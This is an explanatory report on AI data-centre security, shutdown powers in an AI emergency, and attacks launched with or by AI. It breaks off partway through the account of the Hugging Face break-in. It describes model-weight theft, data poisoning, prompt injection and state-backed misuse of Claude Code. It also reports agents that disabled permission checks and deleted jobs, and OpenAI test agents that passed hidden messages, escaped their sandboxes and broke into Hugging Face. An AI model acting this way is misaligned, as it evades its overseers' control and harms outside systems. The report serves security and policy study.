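# Cyber risks from AI in data centres and networks, and government powers in an AI emergency

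## What does AI need from data centres and networks, and what is an AI emergency?

Artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions, writes software and operates other computers runs mostly in data centres. An AI data centre is a building or campus of specialised computers, with power, cooling and network equipment, where companies train or run AI models. AI cannot run without electricity, network links and a few suppliers, and hospitals, banks and utilities are building it into work that they cannot easily stop. Intruders can attack the data centres, as can AI running inside them attack other people's computers. In 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States proposed powers to issue a shutdown order, a legally binding government order to stop or restrict an AI system or data centre. The press calls this a "kill switch". What an order would switch off depends on how the computers,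 networks and AI systems are connected.

### From a question to an answer

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or take actions. Suppose a pharmacist in Leeds asks a chatbot about two medicines. The browser encrypts the question and sends it across the internet to a gateway, a computer that checks the account, enforces limits on use and keeps a log. Routing software then picks a model, a region and a group of machines. *A Day in the Life of a Prompt White Paper*, from the network equipment maker Cisco, describes what happens next. An ordinary processor in a server cuts the text into tokens, the fragments of words that a model handles as numbers, and puts it in a queue with other people's requests. Specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), process the whole question and then produce the answer one token at a time. Each token goes to the pharmacist's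 screen as it is produced.

In Cisco's worked example the first token takes about 350 milliseconds, of which the queue accounts for 120, processing the question for 180 and the network for only 40. Distance adds so little delay that the pharmacist cannot tell whether the chips are in Yorkshire or Texas, though their location matters a good deal to a government that wants to reach them. Cisco expects the network's share to grow with the spread of AI agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites, with little human supervision. An agent may call on the model many times for one task, and each call adds delay. Agents also send traffic outwards, because they can log in to other computers and change things there, whereas a plain chatbot returns text to the person who asked.

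Training comes earlier and produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The first stage of training, which uses the most computing, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). No customer is waiting for a reply, and the chips mostly exchange results with one another over a fast internal network (which large models also need for inference), separate from the one that carries users' requests. So cutting a site off from the internet would stop the chatbot at once, but a training run inside could carry on, at least for a while. If the run were stopped, the developer would lose time and money, though it already bears some of that risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in its prospectus that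 no given run is sure to succeed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

When training ends, the developer can copy the model's weights to as many sites as it needs. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own computers. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may therefore be running in many places, and shutting down one data centre stops it only there.

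### Who controls what

No single company runs all of this, though some large technology companies own several layers. The usual division of control is roughly as follows.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Do the calculations | The chip maker designs them; a cloud company or AI developer owns them |
| Servers | House the chips, processors and memory | The cloud company |
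| Management software | Starts, stops, updates and repairs servers remotely | The cloud company, using code from equipment makers |
| Network | Joins chips to one another and the site to the internet | The cloud company inside, telecoms companies outside |
| Power | Brings in electricity and bridges interruptions with batteries and generators | The utility up to the site, the landlord within it |
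| Cooling | Carries heat away by air or liquid | The landlord |
| Staff | Guard, maintain and repair | The landlord, the cloud company and their contractors |
| Cloud tenants | Run their own software on rented machines | AI developers and other customers, each within its own account |

British guidance from CPNI, the predecessor of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), makes the operator responsible for the perimeter, site and building in most cases, and encourages customers to add protection around their own networking equipment. The operator also controls access to the "meet-me rooms", where outside networks connect to the building's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a small separate controller, found in many servers, that lets staff manage a machine independently of the software the tenant is running on it.

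The layers also affect one another. When thousands of chips work on one job, they start and pause together, so the site's demand for electricity rises and falls sharply. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) treats these swings as a design problem spanning the rack, the building and the public grid. A utility may therefore see the effects of a computing job it knows nothing about.

A single site can involve many parties, as the one in Abilene, Texas, does. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, set out to build and co-own the campus and lease it to the cloud company Oracle, according to Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*. Oracle owns the Nvidia-designed chips, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the power available to the computers alone at 824 megawatts. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings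 Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reported that early training and inference had begun on the campus. Microsoft owns the chips at the expansion site, which is still under construction, and will probably use them, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

An official who wanted to stop one dangerous job in Abilene would have to know which company to call. The landlord could presumably cut the power to a hall without knowing what was running in it. Oracle could stop particular servers. Probably only OpenAI would know which of its jobs was dangerous and whether copies were running elsewhere. Commercial ties complicate this further. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing, have invested in it, sell its models and compete with it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

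### Victim, source and supplier

A criminal gang could attack an AI data centre by stealing a maintenance contractor's password and using it to get into the site's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and cooling plant. If the gang stopped the coolant, the servers would shut down before they overheated, and a chatbot that runs on them could be unavailable for two days. The staff would need to get the intruders out and the site running again.

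An attack carried out by or with AI running in a data centre calls for nearly the opposite response, because the data centre is working normally and somebody has to stop the computation. For example, someone with a stolen credit card might rent an agent and set it to break into the billing systems of forty water companies overnight. An agent that a developer is testing might also start doing this without being told to.

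Even without an attack, AI can fail an infrastructure operator that relies on it. For example, if a developer updates the hosted model that a regional electricity company uses to forecast demand, the forecasts could drift and leave too few power stations running at the evening peak. Switching the model off helps only if the control room still has people who can forecast without it. Electricity is part of a country's critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm it, as are water, health care, communications and payments. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no technique that could ensure the reliability these uses require. Outages are a risk as well as bad output, and American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that interruptions at data centres can now put vital national functions at risk.

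A data centre can be the victim of an attack, the source of one and an essential supplier at the same time, because its customers share it. Cloud companies divide physical machines into virtual ones and rent them to customers who know nothing of each other. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes this shared cloud layer as an opening for attackers that existing arrangements for finding and fixing software flaws were not designed to cover. An intruder who takes over the cloud company's accounts makes the site a victim, and if the intruder then uses the stolen computing power to attack a bank, the site is also a source. The same site may be running a hospital's scheduling software, so cutting the power to stop the attack would also stop the hospital's service. Attacks can also start inside a company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company's own agents compromised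 an internal software store in July 2026 and caused an outage.

### What makes it an emergency

An AI emergency is a sudden, severe threat caused or worsened by an AI system, in which government must decide within hours or days. British and American bills set different legal thresholds for one, but the idea predates them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined three "time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI": a system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

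Nobody has settled how severe an AI incident must be to count as an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents into three classes of severity, but it covers only catastrophes, which probably leaves out most of what a duty officer would see on the first night.

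An AI agent can take thousands of actions while officials are still arranging a call, and Gruetzemacher notes that some kinds of incident could unfold faster than people can make decisions. There may still be warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that loss of control will build up gradually and then arrive suddenly, so officials may have weeks of weak signals and then only a few hours to act on them.

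An AI emergency also involves uncertainty about its cause, its extent and whether it is still going on. This uncertainty is the main difference between an AI emergency and the problems governments already know. An ordinary cyber incident, such as a data breach or a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock up files and demand payment), can be very serious. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted an average of four "nationally significant" attacks a week in the year to September 2025, according to Mondaq. Yet the victim can usually isolate its machines, call in specialists and restore from backups, and ministers seldom have to make urgent decisions. A ransomware attack does not become an AI emergency because the gang used a chatbot to polish its ransom note, since the response is the same as it would be without the AI.

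An ordinary outage is simpler still. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud, an example that NPSA uses in its guidance. Customers suffered, but everyone could see what had happened, and the fire could not copy itself to another site or adapt to the response, as an AI system might. An outage comes closer to an AI emergency if officials cannot rule out that an AI system caused it and may cause another.

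### Misuse or loss of control

Misuse means that a person directs an AI system to do harm. Loss of control means that the system acts against its operator's intentions and the operator cannot promptly correct or stop it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions of loss of control and found that they varied too much to extract a common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a high bar by requiring that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. This definition suits research on catastrophes better than it suits an emergency, because three hours into an emergency nobody knows how costly regaining control will be.

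Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. If someone misuses an AI system, a government can look for that person, have the account closed, and threaten or arrest them. After a loss of control there may be nobody to threaten, and the government urgently needs to find out where the system is running and who can stop it there. But intent does not always separate the two cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would be misuse at the start and loss of control soon after. Gruetzemacher adds cases with no hostile intent on either side, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise.

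These can all look alike to the victim, who sees commands, stolen passwords and traffic from rented machines. A developer or cloud company, perhaps abroad, holds the records that would tell them apart by showing who gave the agent its instructions and what they were. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, no developer has any records. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, about an intrusion in July 2026, described the operator's speed and autonomy as new, whether the operator was human or a model, but not the techniques.

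The victim of that intrusion was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It told the police that an autonomous agent had broken in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) raised the possibility that the model behind the agent was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither was correct. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped from an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If ministers have to decide within hours, they may have to act before they know whose model is responsible.

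*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how that gap could affect a government. RAND ran one scenario four times with groups that included current and former American officials, playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw no way to do both. Because the designers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, the exercise is weak evidence of how hard attribution would be in practice, but it is fair evidence that a government's response would depend heavily on it.

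The players also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was responsible. According to Smith and colleagues, these included strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre is harder if a hospital or a power company depends on it.

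## How can AI data centres be attacked, and how well are they defended?

People attack AI data centres to copy a model, learn how its developer trained it, tamper with it, put it out of service, or use the computers for themselves. A thief who wants the model weights needs the machines to keep running and will try to go unnoticed, whereas someone who wants to interrupt the service may need only a drone. These attacks require different defences, some of which conflict. For example, keeping spare copies of a model in other cities helps a company recover from a fire, but also gives it more copies to guard.

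### Stealing the weights

A model's weights contain most of what its developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights pays only the running costs and can use the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The developer cannot get the weights back, and a shutdown order can reach only the copies that officials can find. By 2024, the weights of one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

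RAND listed 38 ways to reach an AI model's weights and found that attackers had used the vast majority of them, though mostly against other targets. Many are ordinary, such as a stolen password, an unpatched program or a copy of the weights kept in a less secure place. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

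Attackers can also target the layers beneath the software that an AI developer controls. Equipment makers supply the firmware, which is the built-in code that starts a chip or server, and the separate controller for remote management. An intruder who takes over either may be able to bypass the developer's own protections. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection.

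Developers that rent machines in a shared cloud also depend on the cloud company to prevent other tenants and its own staff from accessing their data in memory. The main technical defence is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so that even someone who controls the server cannot read it. Current chips provide only part of this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's ordinary processor, and chip makers do not design the protection to withstand physical attack.

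The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders, meaning people with legitimate access, including contractors, are a significant source of risk. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report.

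Bloomberg, as relayed in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, described what may be the same incident. It reported that a group guessed the model's online location from details exposed in a breach of Mercor, a supplier of training data, and used one member's access as a contractor. Nobody obtained the weights, so the case is evidence more about the risk from suppliers than about theft. Suppliers were also the most frequently reported cause of data breaches among British organisations that IBM surveyed for a 2025 report, at 18% of incidents, according to Mondaq.

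A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to the weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy then improves on tests of high-risk skills. The text that Anthropic's Fable 5 writes between its actions is especially useful for training a copy, so a smaller model paraphrases it. When Anthropic trained models on the paraphrased transcripts, the copies gained clearly less in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it, according to ai.rud.is.

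### Stealing the training methods

A method that makes training cheaper may be short enough to explain in one conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing for the same result, so a spy who steals the newer methods for that developer would save it a great deal of money.

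Guarding the data centre does little to prevent the theft of AI developers' methods, because these are also in source code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some can be worked out from stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which methods could leak. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible even for amateurs. The study mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This causes little disruption at the lower levels of protection. The highest levels could mean shielded offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which would be a heavy burden in a field that depends on researchers talking to each other.

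### Corrupting a model or its data

A saboteur can tamper with a model while it is still being developed. Developers collect training data from outside, and someone can plant material in it that makes the finished model misbehave, perhaps only in response to a particular cue. This attack is called data poisoning. An insider or intruder could get a similar result by changing the training code. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers hold all outside data in a separate area until software and then people have checked it. But they concede that the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection is still an open research problem.

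After a model is trained, an attacker could replace its weights or alter its answers before they reach users. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, according to the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. While building it, the company began signing all tokens passed between its internal systems, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Such a check would detect replaced weights but presumably not poisoning, because a poisoned model would pass as the genuine one.

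RAND's study covered only theft, so its 38 attack routes do not include poisoning. A developer could therefore meet a demanding RAND security level and still have weak protection against sabotage such as poisoning. For a hospital or grid operator that relies on the model, sabotage may well be a more serious problem than theft.

### Interrupting service

Drones have done the most visible damage. On 1 March 2026 they hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and alleged that the sites supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that, at two of the sites, it could not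 restore data that customers had stored nowhere else, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had backups or could still copy their data, and resumed work in other regions. More than six months after the strikes, the Abu Dhabi and Bahrain sites were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

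In October 2026 Ukraine used drones to knock out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, after Russia struck Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. The sites housed Yandex's supercomputers, which run on American-designed Nvidia chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have difficulty replacing those chips. A strike at Kaluga took parts of Russia's largest data centre offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. That 63-megawatt site is much smaller than the 824-megawatt data centre in Abilene.

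As far as is known, none of these sites was training a frontier model, but the sites that do train them are even larger and just as immobile. Fences and guards do not stop drones, and The News International notes that governments give defending data centres a lower priority than defending oil refineries or desalination plants. The practical protection is to keep copies elsewhere, though some countries restrict this by requiring companies to keep data within their borders. Investors have noticed the danger, and by September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, according to MSN.

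An intruder might achieve something similar through the operational technology that runs the cooling and power. Maintenance firms often need remote access to this equipment, so their security matters as much as the operator's. RAND's third security level already requires a developer to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners. A British bill would let regulators impose legal duties on firms that supply data centres with cooling, power management or security, according to Mondaq.

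Interruptions can also start inside, without an attacker. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a group of linked machines, that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this, according to ai.rud.is. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing the permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

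### Using the computers without permission

Stolen access is valuable even to someone who doesn't want the weights, because computing is expensive and a capable model is useful. Anthropic has seen intruders take over a customer's account or API key and use the model to attack that customer. It caught several only by looking at many requests together, since no single request looked harmful. The company is therefore moving towards keeping 30 days of data for its most capable models. ai.rud.is points out that this overrides the wishes of customers who had asked it to keep no data, and suggests that heavily regulated customers may leave.

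Another method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker. Anthropic argues that this is difficult to do at scale. Criminals already have a strong motive to try, because reliably hijacking agents could give them large amounts of free computing, but nobody has found a significant operation of that kind. The argument is reasonable but rather weak as evidence, because a criminal who had succeeded would want to keep it quiet.

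The unauthorised user may also be an AI system that already runs on the machines, as when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's internal software store in July 2026. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines as a kind of insider, and expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against it too. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists ranked possible security projects. The ten they rated most cost-effective included working out how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it.

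### RAND's five security levels

Defences that stop an amateur hacker will not stop an intelligence agency, so RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. It matched each group with a security level (SL) and a list of minimum measures. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | A modern cloud provider, multifactor login, access logs |
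| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
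| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in the priority of the attacks they are meant to withstand. Leading agencies can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, but even the strongest states attempt only a handful of top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

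The levels are informed guesses, and the experts RAND consulted agreed less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Few past cases can settle these questions, because the vast majority of the most serious state attacks never become public, according to many national security experts who spoke to RAND. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

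### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker added that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, which would not meet security level 2 (SL2).

Anthropic has published a fair amount about its own security. In May 2025 it adopted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its August 2026 risk report says the controls are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also believes that no other frontier developer can stop these attackers. In RAND's terms, Anthropic's security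 is roughly SL3 with a gap for skilled insiders, although outsiders cannot check even that. The risk report lists ten controls and blacks out caveats to six, without identifying which six.

Anthropic has had lapses within that scope as well. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran all traffic from its human-feedback suppliers, about 50,000 people, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. According to ai.rud.is, the company later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. In an earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them tolerable at that model's level of ability but not for much more capable models.

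The third version of Anthropic's safety policy recommends SL4 security for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, even the chief executive, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic will not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, and it describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments".

One of those goals was to find out whether a developer could work on an isolated network. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the project to focus on fixing ordinary weaknesses, and doubted that isolation was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this would slow its staff, but had set aside the matching physical protection. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also added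 physical security to its goals because it is building its own data centres. It aims to complete most of a long list of general improvements by July 2027.

SL5 was first set out in a table in a report and now has a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. Thiergart and colleagues propose cutting a developer's most sensitive network off from the internet entirely and keeping the weights in still more isolated enclaves inside it, each in a single building. Only approved and signed code could run there. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

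### What an upload cap can and cannot do

Model weights are very large, and most legitimate transfers out of a data centre are small, so a limit on outgoing data should hinder a thief much more than a user. SL4 requires the limit to be enforced in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot remove it.

A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) if each is stored in two bytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the whole model out in about 4.4 hours. If outgoing data were capped at 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days.

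The 200-day estimate assumes that the thief copies the model at full size and under a single cap. Rounding each parameter to half a byte first would cut the time to 50 days, and the model would be somewhat worse but usually still useful. If the developer also keeps copies at four sites with a separate cap at each, a thief inside all four could take a quarter of the rounded model from each and finish in under two weeks. The developer therefore has to set one cap for all the sites combined.

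Legitimate traffic also has to fit under the cap. Ten gigabytes is enough to send a million people about 1,700 words each. A chatbot that sent that much to each of 100 million people a day would need a daily cap of one terabyte, and a thief who could use all of it could steal the model in two days. A ten-gigabyte cap therefore suits a site for training or research much better than one that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and they suggest sending out less, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers. This limitation may be why the experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed so strongly about caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to normal work.

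A cap on outbound data doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The SL5 draft even requires staff to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, so the couriers need guarding too. The cap also doesn't prevent distillation, because the transcripts it requires are small. If each is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them take up one gigabyte, a tenth of the daily allowance. A stolen training method takes up even less. Nor does the cap block poisoned data from coming in, and an intruder who uses the model inside the data centre needs to send out almost nothing.

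A patient thief may accept a delay of 200 days. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so the delay helps only if somebody is looking for the leak and finds it.

### The price of stronger security

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any large company, and few people argue about the burden they impose. The argument is about SL4 and SL5, where researchers lose easy access to their own models, engineers cannot connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault, and a training run spread over several sites may become impossible because the enclaves cannot exchange enough data. Chips with the right protections take years to design, and a developer cannot add shielding to a finished building at short notice.

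A developer that accepts all this while its rivals do not will probably fall behind them, which helps to explain why Anthropic will not commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that would profit from this spending, though RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

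The case for paying is that theft cannot be undone and is becoming more attractive as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder. Anthropic itself expects this effect, according to ai.rud.is. SL5 may also be needed before it is ready. Thiergart and colleagues designed it chiefly for a developer that is close to automating AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target. If both dates are right, the most valuable models will spend their first year or more behind defences that their developers do not expect to stop a determined state.

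Open-weight models weaken the case for strong security, because there is little to gain from stealing a model as capable as one anyone can download. According to ai.rud.is, the open-weight GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If that is right, guarding Mythos 5 against a foreign state protects Anthropic's business more than it protects the public. Strong security is most valuable for a model well ahead of anything freely available, and only while it stays ahead. For such a model, even a delay of 200 days could be very valuable.

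## What has happened when AI systems attacked other people's networks?

Even a well-guarded data centre can be the source of an attack on someone else. Since late 2025, developers, governments and victims have described a series of attacks that used AI. In some, people misused AI to attack targets they had chosen. In others, an AI agent broke into an outsider's computers to complete a task, though nobody had asked it to break in. Much of what the public knows about these attacks comes from AI companies' disclosures.

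### People using AI to attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed in November that spies had used the company's own product to do most of their work. They used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, to automate 80–90% of each intrusion, from scouting the target to collecting the data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group breached only a small number of its targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

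The 80–90% figure is AI's share of the labour, and a state agency could presumably have hired people to do the same work. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence for AI making spying cheaper than for AI making it more successful. Anthropic could describe the campaign only because the attackers used a model it hosts rather than an open-weight one.

By May 2026, Google had disrupted a criminal group that had used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw and turn it into a weapon, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Google gave few details, and its analyst John Hultquist said there were "good reasons" for that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an "industrial" scale. Google sells security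 services, so it has some interest in saying this.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a wider range of cases, because victims report to it. In the year to 31 August 2026 it received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). That is about one and a half nationally significant cases a week, compared with four a week in the previous year's count, though the two counts may not be comparable. The NCSC had observed attackers using AI in real attacks, but none of that use had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

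The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, after that count ended. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), attackers connect a model to conventional hacking tools, and the model plans steps, checks the results and tries again. Some of these attacks took services down or gave the attackers a foothold for later. The NCSC again found that the weaknesses were old and that ordinary attackers could have exploited them without AI, but the attempts were now faster, more persistent and cheaper. The age of the weaknesses is only partly reassuring, since many organisations have probably escaped attack so far only because nobody had time to try them.

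In November 2026, someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, but AI's part in the attack is uncertain. Staff detected the intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution. Several were still offline on Saturday, when the department confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal. The department had found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal details, though it was still investigating.

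Two days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools, explained how the attackers used them or identified the attackers. International Business Times UK cautioned against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. The attack itself is established, but AI's role remains a ministerial suspicion until investigators publish such a finding. Nothing public suggests that an AI system acted on its own. The known disruption came from the department's decision to switch off services, which it might well have made whatever tools the attackers had used.

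### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the best-documented case of AI acting beyond its instructions. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. In each task, an agent must break into a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof.

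OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

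There had been signs of trouble since May. During training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, which they were supposed to use only for installing programs. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, tightened its controls and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The managers handling the outage did not realise that agents were using the store to talk to each other.

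On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the store and asked for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

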